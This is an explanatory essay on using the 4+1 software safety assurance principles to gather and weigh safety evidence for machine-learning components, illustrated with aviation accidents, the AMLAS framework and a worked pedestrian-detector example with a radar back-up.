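# Using software safety principles to collect and judge safety evidence for deployed machine learning

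## The 4+1 software safety principles and what changes when software is learned from data

Software safety assurance is the branch of engineering that judges whether software is fit to control things that can hurt people. It developed around aircraft, railways, reactors and medical devices, and its methods are recorded in a long series of standards. *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance* (Hawkins, Habli and Kelly, 2013) reduced those standards to five short statements. Four concern the software itself, and the fifth sets how sure one has to be about the other four, so the set is called the 4+1 principles.

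The standards behind the principles date from when people wrote software by hand. A machine learning (ML) component, such as the part of a car's software that recognises pedestrians in camera images, learns its behaviour from examples instead. Much of the evidence that engineers would normally collect either doesn't exist for such a component or doesn't show the same thing as it does for handwritten software. The wording of the principles doesn't depend on how the software was made, so engineers can still use them to organise the search for evidence.

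### Hazards, requirements and safety cases

No system is perfectly safe. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the US science advisory body, defines risk as a function of how often harm occurs and how severe it is. A system counts as safe when its risk is below the level society tolerates. That level depends on how the system is used, so the same aircraft can be allowed more risk on a military mission than on a commercial flight.

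A hazard is a condition of the whole system that can lead to an accident in some circumstances. An aircraft without a working stall warning is in a hazardous condition, but this harms nobody on a flight that never approaches a stall. *Fundamental Principles of Software Safety Assurance*, a set of lecture slides by Kelly, describes an accident as the result of a hazard combined with an environment. Software can't injure anyone by itself, but it contributes to hazards through what it controls or monitors. A safety requirement is a verifiable statement of what the software must or must not do to keep a hazard under control.

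Evidence is any recorded result offered in support of a safety claim, such as a test report, an analysis, the minutes of a review or a record from the field. A safety case uses this evidence in a structured argument that the system is, in Kelly's definition, "acceptably safe to operate in a particular context". The argument no longer holds when the context changes. Kelly also warns against handing over test results without an argument and expecting the reader to work out whether the system is safe.

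### Five principles from many standards

Avionics engineers work to DO-178C, railway engineers to EN 50128, car makers to ISO 26262, and several industries share IEC 61508. These standards differ in vocabulary, in concepts and in the techniques they recommend. Hawkins and colleagues saw two costs in that. Certifiers in different sectors had no common reference, and engineers who followed one standard to the letter could tick every box and lose sight of what the boxes were for. So they looked for what stayed constant across the standards and good practice:

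1. Principle 1: safety requirements for the software "shall be defined to address the software contribution to system hazards". Find out how the software could help to cause each hazard, and write down what it must do about it.
2. Principle 2: the intent behind those requirements "shall be maintained throughout requirements decomposition". Each time someone turns a requirement into more detailed ones, the details must still achieve what the original was for.
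3. Principle 3: "Software safety requirements shall be satisfied." Show that the finished software does what the requirements say.
4. Principle 4: "Hazardous behaviour of the software shall be identified and mitigated." Look for dangerous things the software does that no requirement mentions.
5. Principle 4+1: confidence in the other four "shall be commensurate to the contribution of the software to system risk". The more harm the software could do, the stronger the evidence has to be.

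The paper calls these principles the "immutable core" of any software safety justification. That gives the standards slightly too much credit, because the paper also says they cover Principle 3 well but are weak on intent under Principle 2 and hardly discuss hazard analysis of the software itself under Principle 4. The principles partly summarize the standards and partly correct them.

Infusion pumps, which feed drugs into a patient at a set rate, show why requirements under Principle 1 have to be specific. *Examples of Reported Infusion Pump Problems*, from the US Food and Drug Administration, describes a fault called key bounce, in which the pump registers one keystroke as several, so that a user enters 10 mL/hour and the device registers 100. A manufacturer's notice reproduced in *Human Error?* describes 4.8 mL/hour becoming 44.8. The hazard is an over-infusion, and the accident follows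 if nobody spots the wrong number when checking the settings. A pump with key bounce can still meet the requirement that it shall deliver the programmed rate, because it delivers exactly the 100 mL/hour in its memory. A requirement that addresses the software's contribution to the hazard would have to name the failure, for instance that one press of a key shall never enter more than one digit.

Hawkins and colleagues cite 87 infusion pump recalls between 2005 and 2009 and more than 56,000 reports to the regulator, of which about 1% were of deaths and 34% of serious injuries. Those counts include flat batteries and cracked casings, so they don't measure the harm from software. However, the FDA's *Infusion Pumps* lists software defects among the most common types of problem.

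### Warsaw, 1993

Principle 2 is harder to grasp and is usually illustrated with the accident of Lufthansa flight 2904. On 14 September 1993 the Airbus A320, with 70 people aboard, landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment. Two people died.

Ground spoilers (panels on the wing that destroy its lift) and thrust reversers slow an aircraft on the runway. In the air they could bring it down. The high-level safety requirement was therefore to deploy neither until the aircraft is on the ground, and it was a sound one. But no sensor measures "on the ground", so the designers had to express it in quantities that sensors do measure. The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) gives the logic. Once the crew had selected them, the spoilers would extend if

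(left strut compressed AND right strut compressed) OR (left wheels above 72 knots AND right wheels above 72 knots),

where a strut is the shock absorber of a main landing gear and needed a load of at least 6,300 kg to compress. The reversers depended on the two struts alone.

The crew expected a crosswind and came in with the right wing low, about 20 knots faster than the usual landing speed because of a windshear warning. The wind had in fact swung round behind them. The right gear touched down 770 metres along a 2,800-metre runway. The left gear followed nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. In between, one strut carried too little load and the wheels, skidding on standing water, did not spin up, so neither half of the condition held and the crew had no means of overriding it. Spoilers and reversers began to work when the left strut compressed, the wheel brakes about four seconds after that,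 and the aircraft left the runway at 72 knots. (Hawkins and colleagues describe a threshold of 12 tons on each gear and no braking at all. The commission's figures are the ones above, and the example survives the correction.)

How much the software logic contributed is debatable. The commission named the crew's decisions as the cause, because the tailwind exceeded the aircraft's limit and the pilots could still have abandoned the landing. It added that design features of the aircraft had affected the crew's actions, and recommended that the manufacturer look into an emergency override. The aircraft covered some 755 metres in the nine seconds between the two touchdowns, and the commission calculated that it would have needed about 310 metres more runway to stop. These distances suggest that the logic contributed, but they don't settle how much, because the wings were still carrying much of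 the weight between touchdowns.

Warsaw shows only that every unit worked to its specification and that the specification was wrong for that landing. The designers used "weight on both legs" to mean "on the ground", and the two agree on nearly every flight. Their version guarded against spoilers deploying in the air, but it relied on that usual agreement for prompt braking after touchdown. The designers could not have avoided the problem by writing a fuller requirement at the start. As Hawkins and colleagues point out, the necessary detail depends on design decisions not yet made, so engineers have to check the intent again at each more detailed level of the design.

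### Satisfaction, side effects and confidence

Most people think of Principle 3 first. NASA's Mars Polar Lander was lost in 1999, probably because a software error shut down its descent engines too early. Hawkins and colleagues list inadequate testing against brief false touchdown signals among the contributing factors.

Principle 4 covers behaviour that could be hazardous but that the requirements leave out. It does not demand flawless code. In 2005 a Boeing 777 flying from Perth to Kuala Lumpur produced spurious warnings and dangerous autopilot commands. One of its accelerometers had failed four years earlier, and the software had rightly ignored it and used a back-up. Then the back-up failed too, and the software, which after a restart no longer recognised the first accelerometer as faulty, went back to using it. The pilot disengaged the autopilot and returned safely. No requirement specified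 the switch back to the faulty accelerometer, which was a side effect of a design decision about restarts. Principles 2 and 4 can be hard to tell apart, and Kelly uses the Warsaw accident to illustrate both.

The last principle is counted separately, as the "+1", because it governs how far to go with each of the other four. Kelly argues that no amount of money could prove a list of safety requirements complete, so someone has to decide how much work is enough. On the Boeing 777, losing the primary flight computer could mean losing control with no other system to fall back on, so its makers used triple redundancy and mathematical proofs. At the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, a separate hard-wired system backs up the computerised reactor protection. The two fail independently enough that the software needed less evidence than it would have needed alone.

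### The usual evidence

For hand-written software, engineers have established kinds of evidence for each principle. Kelly's slides list most of them, and each kind depends on a property of the software that is easy to take for granted.

| Principle | Usual evidence | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fault trees, hazard and operability studies | Knowing the ways in which each function can fail |
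| 2 | Traceability records, requirements reviews, formal refinement | Requirements that break down step by step into code |
| 3 | Tests against each requirement, code coverage, proof | Code whose structure determines its behaviour |
| 4 | Static analysis, coding rules, trusted tools, design reviews | Code and designs in which a reader or a tool can recognise danger |
| 4+1 | Integrity levels, which scale the effort to the risk | Agreement on which techniques suit which level |

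A fault tree starts from a hazard and works backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it. Traceability means recording how each requirement links to the broader one above it and to the code and tests below it. Static analysis checks code for errors, such as division by zero, without running it.

Code coverage measures how much of a program the tests have exercised. The strictest aviation level requires a form of coverage in which tests show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For the Warsaw logic, that would require a test with the right strut compressed, the left strut extended and wheel speed below 72 knots, which were the conditions of the accident. The test would pass, because the spoilers would stay shut as specified. So the conventional evidence never guaranteed safety. Good traceability would not have helped either, because a link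 between two requirements doesn't show that they mean the same thing.

### How an ML component is made

An automated vehicle might use an ML component to detect pedestrians. A camera supplies frames, ordinary software adjusts their brightness and size, and the detector (the ML component) returns a box in the image and the label "pedestrian" for each person it finds. Other software tracks the boxes from frame to frame, combines them with information from other sensors, and passes the result to the part of the system that controls the brakes. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar layout for road signs as its worked example. In both cases, the detector can miss an object, put it in the wrong place or give it the wrong label. The vehicle-level hazard is that the vehicle keeps moving towards a person in its path without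 braking. Missing the person in a single frame will seldom cause this, but missing them in several consecutive frames when they are a few metres ahead may.

University of York's *Implementing requirements using ML* divides the making of such a component into four stages: data management, model learning, model verification and model deployment. Data management for the detector means collecting street images, having people draw and label the boxes, and setting some images aside for later testing. This gives a training set of n pairs,

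T = {(x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂), …, (xₙ, yₙ)},

in which each x is an image and each y the correct answer for it. The assumption is that some function f turns images into correct answers, y = f(x). Nobody can write f down. Training looks for a function h that approximates it.

In a neural network, h contains millions or billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters. The developers choose a loss function, which measures how far h(x) is from y over the training set (missed people, wrong labels, misplaced boxes), and an algorithm gradually adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss. One high-definition frame holds 1920 × 1080 × 3 values, about 6.2 million, so developers usually shrink or cut up the image first. They want h to agree with f on images outside T, which a low training loss alone doesn't prove. In the verification stage, they therefore run the model on images not used in training. Deployment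 then connects the model to the camera, the tracking software and the brakes, which can introduce new faults even if the model hasn't changed.

*Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (2019), a survey of methods for each stage of that lifecycle, argues that assurance has to follow the whole process. A reviewer of hand-written software can at least go back to the code, but a trained model's behaviour was shaped by the choice of images, labels, loss function and stopping point.

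### Three features that disturb conventional practice

First, learned software has no line-by-line specification. Engineers train a person detector because they can't define what a person looks like in terms of pixel values. They can still write the top requirement, roughly that the detector shall find a person in the vehicle's path early enough for the vehicle to stop. Below that level, according to Paterson and colleagues, representative data sets replace the detailed specification. The examples stand in for the intent, as strut loads stood in for "on the ground", and they can fail in the same way. A data set in which every pedestrian walks upright matches the intent in most situations, but not when someone in the road is crouching or lying down.

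McCloskey, Allsopp and Carter (2019), in *Towards a Safety Argument for Autonomous Systems that Use Machine Learning*, restated all five principles for ML and found that only Principle 2 needed new wording. Their version says that the detailed design "shall embody the intent of the software safety requirements" and does not mention decomposition. ML developers work by trial and error, and their choices of data and model affect each other, so there is no clear hierarchy through which to decompose a requirement. As a practical substitute, Ashmore, of the British defence laboratory Dstl, suggests listing the cases the requirement has to cover, then asking how the training data represent each case and how the verification work deals with it.

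A second difficulty is that a reader cannot trace a requirement to the code that implements it. In *Progress Towards the Assurance of Non-Traditional Software*, an early attempt to extend the 4+1 principles to neural networks, Lennon and Ashmore (2017) observed that the same generic network software could be trained to perform two very different functions. The parameters determine the behaviour. Code coverage therefore loses most of its meaning, since a single image can exercise nearly every line of the program that runs a network, whether or not the image shows a person. Reading the parameters doesn't help either. The National Academies consider it impossible at present to find errors or gaps in coverage by inspecting a large model's internals.

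People disagree about how much established software safety practice still applies when software is learned from data. Paterson and colleagues say that the established methodologies are not applicable to ML components. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) retains them for the platforms on which a model is trained and run, but says they do not catch weaknesses within the model. The second position seems better for developers. A division by zero in the image-resizing code can disable the vehicle's vision just as a badly trained network can, and static analysis will still find it. The limits of established methods are more serious for the model itself, because classical assurance depends on a thorough understanding of a system's internal design, as Bloomfield and Rushby explain in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024).

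Finally, errors remain after training. When engineers find a bug in hand-written software, they can usually locate its cause and remove it. Training, however, rarely brings the loss to zero, and even zero loss would not guarantee correct answers on new images. Developers therefore expect a detector to make errors in service but can't say beforehand which frames it will get wrong, even though the same frame will normally give the same answer.

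The National Academies compare a 5% error rate, which they rate as excellent on the image-recognition benchmark ImageNet, with the failure rates below 10⁻⁹ that critical subsystems can achieve under IEC 61508. The comparison is rough because the first figure is wrong labels per image and the second is dangerous failures per hour, and most wrong labels endanger nobody. Still, at ten frames a second the detector can be wrong 36,000 times an hour, and Bloomfield and Rushby hold that testing alone can't deliver very high confidence. The National Academies conclude that statistical learning by itself will not close the gap, and that designers will have to build systems whose decisions allow for uncertain perception. The designers of the pedestrian detector therefore have to ask what else in the vehicle will prevent a collision when the software is wrong, a question similar to the one the engineers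 at Sizewell B faced.

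## Choosing an evidence framework and setting how much evidence is needed

The more protection the rest of the vehicle provides, the less the detector has to provide, so its developers need less evidence. They need a structure for that evidence before they can work out how much is enough. Without one, a missing item is easy to overlook, because a project soon produces more labelling rules, test logs and supplier certificates than anyone can keep in mind.

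The 4+1 principles offer such a structure. They are short enough to remember, but they lack the detail an engineer needs to decide what to record about a folder of street images. Several groups have published more detailed schemes for ML.

### AMLAS

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is the framework closest to the principles. A research programme at the University of York published it as guidance in February 2021, and Paterson and colleagues wrote the journal version. Hawkins and Habli, two of the three people behind the 4+1 principles, helped write AMLAS.

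AMLAS is a six-stage process that runs alongside development. Its 18 activities use or produce 36 documents, data sets and other items. At the end of each stage, engineers fill in an argument pattern, a diagram of claims with blanks for project details. The top claim in the first pattern is that a named component "satisfies its allocated system safety requirements in the defined environment". For a pedestrian detector, the engineers would write its name in the blank and attach a description of the vehicle and its operational design domain (the conditions it is designed and approved to operate in). They then break the claim into smaller ones until each rests on a piece of evidence, such as a test report. A blank they cannot fill shows where evidence is missing.

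The stages can be matched to the principles by what engineers have to show at each one:

| AMLAS stage | What engineers have to show | Main principle |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Which system safety requirements fall to the component, and in what environment | 1 |
| 2. Requirements | The requirements on the model still express those system requirements | 2 |
| 3. Data management | The data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced enough | 2 |
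| 4. Model learning | The type of model and the way of training it suit the requirements | 2 and 3 |
| 5. Model verification | The model meets the requirements on data its developers did not use | 3 |
| 6. Model deployment | It still meets them on the vehicle's hardware, and someone watches for broken assumptions | 3 and part of 4 |

This pairing is debatable, but it shows some areas that AMLAS covers thinly. The first pattern includes the assumption that the system safety process found the right requirements, so vehicle-level hazard analysis lies outside AMLAS. Paterson and colleagues accept this and say that users must combine AMLAS with guidance on the whole system.

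Principle 4 has no stage of its own. Instead, feedback between stages and monitoring in service reveal unforeseen hazards. For example, deploying a tool for diagnosing prostate cancer revealed that the software could classify a case correctly and still mark too little of the tissue, which the original hazard analysis had missed. Principle 4+1 also gets little coverage. Paterson and colleagues suggest arguing separately for confidence in the documents that describe the system and its environment, but leave those arguments out of the diagrams for clarity. The stages also have no scale of criticality.

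Other teams have tried AMLAS on real designs. Borg and colleagues used it for an emergency braking system that reacts to pedestrians, which is very similar to the detector discussed here, and another group applied the full process to a wildfire alert system. Paterson and colleagues describe the published record as "some evidence of applicability", mostly for supervised learning. They still consider how to set precise metrics for safety requirements and how to justify data requirements on safety grounds to be open questions.

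### Lists of objectives and evidence

The Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a professional network, took a looser approach in its guidance SCSC-153B, which lists 44 objectives for autonomous systems and lets users arrange the evidence in any form of argument. Fourteen objectives concern the platform, meaning the whole vehicle and what it should and should not do. Eleven concern the architecture around the learned part, such as "incorrect computation outputs are tolerated". The other 19 concern the computation itself, including its data, software and hardware.

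The architecture objectives fill much of the gap that AMLAS leaves under Principle 4, and the platform objectives cover, for example, training for the people who use and maintain the vehicle. The working group has applied the objectives to a number of projects, but acknowledges that their justification is still much stronger in theory than in practice.

The US Federal Aviation Administration and NASA have worked with three overarching properties of the whole aircraft. Intent means that the specified behaviour is what people want, correctness means that the implementation matches the specification, and innocuity means that anything extra in the implementation has no unacceptable effect. Intent roughly corresponds to Principles 1 and 2 but doesn't mention decomposition, so it is easier to apply to a trained model. However, the three properties give even less detailed guidance than the five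 principles for software.

For detail, a developer can turn to *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024), a NASA catalogue of evidence for learned components in aircraft. It covers neural networks that engineers train on labelled data and then freeze, and it groups the evidence under operating context, requirements, data, performance, architecture and verification. The catalogue defines evidence as a product of the development process together with a statement about that product that someone can verify. For example, a folder of night-time images becomes evidence only when it comes with a statement that a reviewer can check by counting, such as "a fifth of the pedestrians in these images wear dark clothes".

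Agogino and colleagues do not say how to determine a component's criticality, or how much evidence is enough at a given level of criticality. They planned to address how much is enough in a later revision.

A team can combine these frameworks, but applying all four in full would mostly duplicate evidence. For the pedestrian detector, it makes sense to organise the top-level claims by the 4+1 principles, which safety engineers from any industry will recognise, and to produce most of the evidence by working through AMLAS. The team can then use the club's architecture objectives as the questions for Principle 4 and check the NASA catalogue for anything it has forgotten.

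### When the model comes from a supplier

Some developers will buy a detector instead of training one. *A Framework for Determining the Sufficiency of Software Safety Assurance* (Hawkins and Kelly, 2012) addresses a similar problem in defence, where one platform contains software from many suppliers, some of it written earlier for another purpose. It describes suppliers who claimed to have developed "safe software" without demonstrating that it was safe, leaving integrators to do expensive extra work to complete the safety case.

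Their framework fixes what a supplier has to show and leaves open how. The buyer first tells the supplier how the software could contribute to hazards of the platform, and how critical each contribution is. Without this the supplier can only describe what the software does, since a company that sells detectors doesn't know how long a particular car takes to stop. The supplier replies with two arguments. The risk argument is that the software keeps its contributions to the hazards under control, and the confidence argument is that the evidence for this is strong enough for their criticality. A supplier who has already followed a standard such as DO-178B can offer that work, but has to show how it addresses each principle and propose a way to fill the gaps. (The 2012 list of principles differs slightly from the later one. It has a separate principle on development errors, which the 2013 paper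 absorbed into Principle 4.)

Hawkins and Kelly accept that a buyer can't change how an existing product was developed, but they still require the product and its evidence to meet the criteria. They don't discuss ML, and their rule is awkward to apply to a trained model whose training records are missing.

The buyer can partly address Principle 3 by testing the model. But the tests provide little evidence if the model was trained on the same images, and without records the buyer can't rule this out for any images that existed when the model was trained. The safest option is to test on new images recorded after the supplier has frozen the model.

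Missing evidence for Principle 2 is harder to replace. A model's outputs don't show whether the people who drew the boxes were told to include wheelchair users, or whether anyone checked their work. In the AMLAS pattern for model learning, the claims about the type of model, its parameters and the development process all depend on the development log, which doesn't exist here. Missing records also make it harder to rule out tampering, and the Safety Critical Systems Club lists tainted pre-trained models as one route for an attack. The supplier may instead offer a long record of use elsewhere, but Hawkins and Kelly warn that such use may not have exposed every relevant error and may have taken place in a different environment.

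Missing records are therefore an assurance deficit, a known gap in the evidence that leaves a safety claim in doubt. The buyer can retrain the model on documented data or use it where safety depends less on it. Teams that train their own detectors can have the same problem, because they seldom train from scratch. In the worked example by Paterson and colleagues, the developers start from a network previously used in an autonomous truck, and justify this by the similarity of the driving scenes. If nobody kept the truck network's records, the evidence for the new detector has the same gap.

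### Are the principles tied to older software?

Ashmore and Sharp (2022), in *Generic Assurance Topics for Any Type of Programmable Content*, doubt that the 4+1 principles suit new technology. They wanted topics that would apply to any programmable device, including quantum and biological computers. They think the principles summarise current practice so well that many people regard them as "wedded tightly to the development of traditional software", with its explicit and traceable hierarchy of requirements.

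This objection concerns a habit of thinking more than the wording, but the habit can do damage. A team could link the requirement to find people in the vehicle's path to an entry called "training set, version 7" and consider Principle 2 satisfied. The link would look like traceability but wouldn't show whether the images match the requirement. Agogino and colleagues confirm that, for functions such as perception, engineers can't readily trace general requirements to the data the way they can to conventional designs.

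Ashmore and Sharp propose to guard against three situations instead: the developer has misunderstood the requirements, some expected behaviour is absent, or some unexpected behaviour is present. These are close to Principles 2, 3 and 4 but leave out the hazard. Ashmore and Sharp say they focus on whether a program meets its user's expectations, not on whether those expectations lead to a safe system. That is a reasonable limit for their purpose, but someone collecting safety evidence would have to add hazards back in.

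They also accept that the principles could still be used for the program while their own topics cover the hardware it runs on, and they find this attractive when the program is largely traditional and the hardware is new. The pedestrian detector is a new kind of program on fairly ordinary chips, so this option doesn't help much there.

Other researchers prefer to extend the established approach. *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* (Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2025), a paper for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, starts from the causes of uncertainty in safety arguments for AI-based systems. It identifies extensions to conventional methods which, combined in one framework, "may go some way" to closing the gap with conventional systems. This modest claim supports conventional assurance in general more than the exact wording of the five principles. Bloomfield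 and Rushby also begin with classical principles and then ask how they apply to AI.

*Assurance of Safety-Critical AI-Enabled Capabilities* (2026) compares assurance principles for human organisations, software and AI, and concludes that the classical principles carry over to AI. However, it finds that some principles map more directly from human organisations to AI than through software assurance. Experienced practitioners at a workshop judged whether the mapping looked right, so the support for it is informed opinion, not a test of whether the principles make systems safer.

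On balance, the case for keeping the principles is better, provided that engineers use McCloskey and colleagues' rewording of Principle 2, which requires the design to embody the intent of the requirements whether or not it has a hierarchy. Changing that one sentence can prevent the misreading without giving up the common reference that the principles provide.

### Setting the required confidence

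Under Principle 4+1, the required confidence depends on how much the software contributes to system risk. Hawkins and colleagues point out that the standards estimate this contribution in different ways. In IEC 61508, the level depends on how much the function has to reduce the risk. DO-178B puts more weight on the severity of the outcome, and ISO 26262 also considers controllability, the chance that the driver or someone else can still avoid the harm. Controllability offers little protection in an automated vehicle without an attentive driver, so a detector that was acceptable as a driver's aid may need far stronger evidence when used in such a vehicle.

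Conventional standards then specify which techniques engineers should use at each level. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), from the ExamAI project, argues that this approach can hardly be adopted for ML. It proposes replacing the rules with a case-by-case argument that the chosen measures are sufficient. The Safety Critical Systems Club still expects the usual ways of assigning levels to work, though it warns that learned components may fail in new ways or much more often. It agrees that it is often unclear which techniques a level should require. It advises teams to keep every objective at every level and vary the effort. It also advises them to record each unused technique that could plausibly have added confidence, along with the reason for not using it, which has to be very strong at high criticality.

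Hawkins and Kelly define their levels by how much doubt may remain, which suits ML better than a list of techniques. For the claim that the software meets its safety requirements, the levels are:

- Critical: absolute assurance, with no uncertainty.
- High: the developers have taken all reasonably practicable steps, and the remaining uncertainty is unlikely to lead to a violation.
- Medium: the remaining uncertainty would lead to a violation only in exceptional circumstances that the developers have defined.
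- Low: a violation is possible, but not expected in normal operation.

No learned detector can reach the critical level as written. Its developers expect errors, and even if the requirement allowed some, a finite set of tests could not show with certainty that the detector stays within that limit. When a component is at this level, collecting more evidence doesn't solve the problem, so the designers have to reduce how much the system depends on it.

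The hard-wired back-up at Sizewell B did this for the software there. The reactor protection as a whole needed the highest integrity level, but the engineers could split the risk between the computerised primary system and the hard-wired secondary one. The reasoning fits in one line:

P(both fail) = P(primary fails) × P(secondary fails, given that the primary has failed).

The credit comes from the second factor, which is small only if the secondary system usually works in the situations where the primary fails. A programming error can't disable a hard-wired system, but both systems could fail if the designers built the same mistaken belief about which reactor conditions call for a shutdown into both. The claim that the systems are independent therefore needs its own evidence.

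The nuclear industry is now considering the same question for ML. Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), which the consultancy wrote for Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, contains two simple ratings of risk. One depends on autonomy. Systems that only inform or advise people rate low, those with limited control rate medium, and fully autonomous ones rate high. The other combines the effect of a failure with how easily people or conventional monitors would notice it:

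| | No impact on safety functions | Minor impact | Significant impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures detectable | Low | Low | Medium |
| Failures undetectable | Low | Medium | High |

Adelard cautions that the autonomy rating is relative, and that an advisory system could still pose a high risk if it misled operators during a critical task. It also warns that a human supervisor may miss failures, because some wrong outputs look plausible. The second rating leaves out how often failures occur, since this may be hard to estimate for ML. Adelard advises against using discrete levels for the difficulty of assurance, which depends on how well people can understand and verify the particular model. The ratings are therefore better for comparing two designs than for looking up a required amount of evidence. Adelard recommends trying out assurance methods on systems with at most limited control before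 moving to full autonomy, and thinks some safety-critical uses may not be feasible.

### The detector with and without a radar brake

Suppose first that the camera detector is the vehicle's only way of detecting people. If it misses someone for long enough, the vehicle doesn't brake, and no driver is watching. The Boeing 777's flight computer similarly had no other system to fall back on. Both of Adelard's ratings are high because the detector controls the brakes without human involvement and its misses are hard to notice. When it misses a pedestrian, it outputs no box, which is also the correct output for an empty road. Its contribution is critical on Hawkins and Kelly's scale, and the detector can't meet that level.

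If the vehicle also has a radar with its own conventional software and its own connection to the brakes, the radar can stop the vehicle when it senses an obstacle too close ahead. A miss by the camera-based detector then becomes detectable whenever the radar returns an echo where the detector has drawn no box. That moves the detector from high to medium in Adelard's second table, at least for people the radar can sense.

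To illustrate the effect with invented figures, suppose the vehicle has to brake for a person once in every 1,000 hours of driving, and society tolerates one failure to brake in 10 million hours. The vehicle may then fail to brake in at most one encounter in 10,000. Without the radar, the detector may miss at most one person in 10,000. A miss here means failing to detect the person throughout the encounter, not in a single frame. With a radar that fails in one encounter in 100, independently of the camera, the detector may miss up to one person in 100, which is 100 times the rate allowed without the radar.

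But the failures may not be independent. A child who steps out between parked cars is hidden from the camera, and the radar may lose the child's weak echo among the strong echoes from the cars. If the radar also fails in a fifth of the encounters that the detector misses, the detector must miss no more than one person in 2,000. If the radar fails in all of them, the limit is one in 10,000, the same as without the radar, even though the radar works in 99 encounters out of 100.

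Developers can estimate this share directly by collecting the encounters that the detector missed and checking the radar recordings from the same moments. The radar's overall reliability, which its supplier is more likely to advertise, doesn't measure this share.

Weather can also remove the benefit. The Safety Critical Systems Club describes a platform with several sensors, some of which work poorly in fog. The fog alone causes nothing unsafe, but one further failure may then be enough to do so. If fog made the camera miss half the people, the camera and radar together would fail in one encounter in 200, 50 times the limit in this example. The developers could exclude dense fog from the operational design domain or make the vehicle drive more slowly in it. Otherwise, they would need strong enough evidence for the radar to justify relying on it almost alone.

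Independence also depends on how the sensors are connected. Many vehicles combine camera and radar data in one piece of software before deciding whether to brake. This can improve detection, but designers can claim little credit for independence, because one fault in the shared software can discard a correct radar echo. Both sensors also depend on the same brakes, and a second sensor can't help if those fail. Braking for every radar echo creates a new hazard, since cars behind may run into a vehicle that stops for no reason. The designers have to include this added risk in their estimate before they claim that the radar reduces risk.

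With these points settled, the developers could reasonably aim for Hawkins and Kelly's high level for the detector. They would have to take every practicable step, but could accept some doubt. The medium level is less demanding overall, but it requires them to define the exceptional circumstances in which the detector may fail, which is difficult for a learned component. They would shift part of their evidence-gathering effort to the radar's software, where conventional tests and analysis work well, and part to the claim of independence.

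These figures are all provisional. In the process described in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025), engineers repeat the safety analysis until it stabilises, and use it to decide how many layers of defence they need and what other subsystems and people must contribute. If later tests show that the camera and the radar miss the same children, the detector's requirement becomes stricter again, and the earlier evidence is no longer sufficient.

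## Evidence that the safety requirements cover the hazards

With the radar brake in place, the pedestrian detector was allowed to miss at most one person in 2,000. That limit concerns one hazard, a vehicle that fails to brake. Before engineers can test a detector against it, someone has to define who counts as a person in the vehicle's path, in which conditions, and how long a miss has to last before it matters. Principle 1 covers this work, which takes four steps for an ML component: describing the operational design domain, analysing the hazards of the whole vehicle within it, finding out how wrong outputs contribute to each hazard, and writing testable requirements for the component.

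AMLAS takes the results of the vehicle-level analysis as given. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) describes a companion process, SACE, that produces these results.

### Describing the domain

An operational design domain can be very narrow. The *OpenODD Concept Paper* from ASAM, a body that standardises data formats for the car industry, gives the example of a driving system that works only on four-lane divided motorways in dry conditions. The paper also argues for a common list of attributes and a common format, so that developers can compare and reuse each other's descriptions. ISO 34503, an international standard from 2023, provides such a list, grouped into scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements (the traffic and the vehicle).

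Suppose the detector's domain is city streets with a 50 km/h speed limit, by day and under street lamps, in rain but not in dense fog. This description covers the roads and the weather reasonably well but hardly covers people. It should also specify whether the detector has to find someone sitting on the kerb or lying in the road after a fall, because every later step depends on this.

In SACE, the domain description comes with a validation report that gives reasons for believing it is correct. McDermid and colleagues think it unrealistic to assume that a system will always stay inside its domain. Fog can come down during a journey, for example, so the requirements have to cover leaving the domain safely.

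### From vehicle hazards to wrong outputs

Conventional hazard analysis mostly covers things that break, but a detector may miss a crouching person when nothing has broken. ISO 21448, the car industry's standard on the "safety of the intended functionality", deals with such cases. A functional insufficiency is a weakness in a system that works as designed, such as a network recognising people mainly by their upright shape. A triggering condition, such as a person bending down to pick up a dropped phone, turns the weakness into hazardous behaviour. The analyst looks for pairs of insufficiencies and triggering conditions.

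According to *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (Gansch, Putze and colleagues, 2025), the standard recommends systems-theoretic process analysis (a search for unsafe control actions and what could lead to them) and cause trees, which are adapted from fault trees. A case study of *AV-SLAF*, a framework that combines the two methods, gives an idea of the work involved. It covered autonomous vehicles in a port, which is a much more orderly setting than city streets, and produced 84 pairs of limitation and triggering condition, along with a partial cause tree for one module.

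Next, the analyst asks how each kind of wrong output would change what the vehicle does. Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*, count an error as safety-relevant only if it changes the decision to make an emergency manoeuvre. Missing someone on the far pavement usually doesn't change that decision. But if the vehicle needs 23 metres to stop and the detector places a person who is 20 metres away at 60 metres, the effect is the same as missing them. A phantom pedestrian causes an unnecessary emergency stop, which is a separate hazard and needs its own requirement.

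How long the detector can miss an object without causing harm depends on the tracking software. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a vehicle approaching a stopped car. The tracker loses the car after nine consecutive misses by the detector, and five more misses lead to a crash. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2025) account for this by using patterns of errors over time as the nodes of a fault tree.

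### Performance and robustness

The last step produces two kinds of requirement. A performance requirement sets how often and how accurately the detector has to be right. A robustness requirement sets the variations under which it has to stay right, such as rain, low sun, dark clothing or a parked car that hides half the person.

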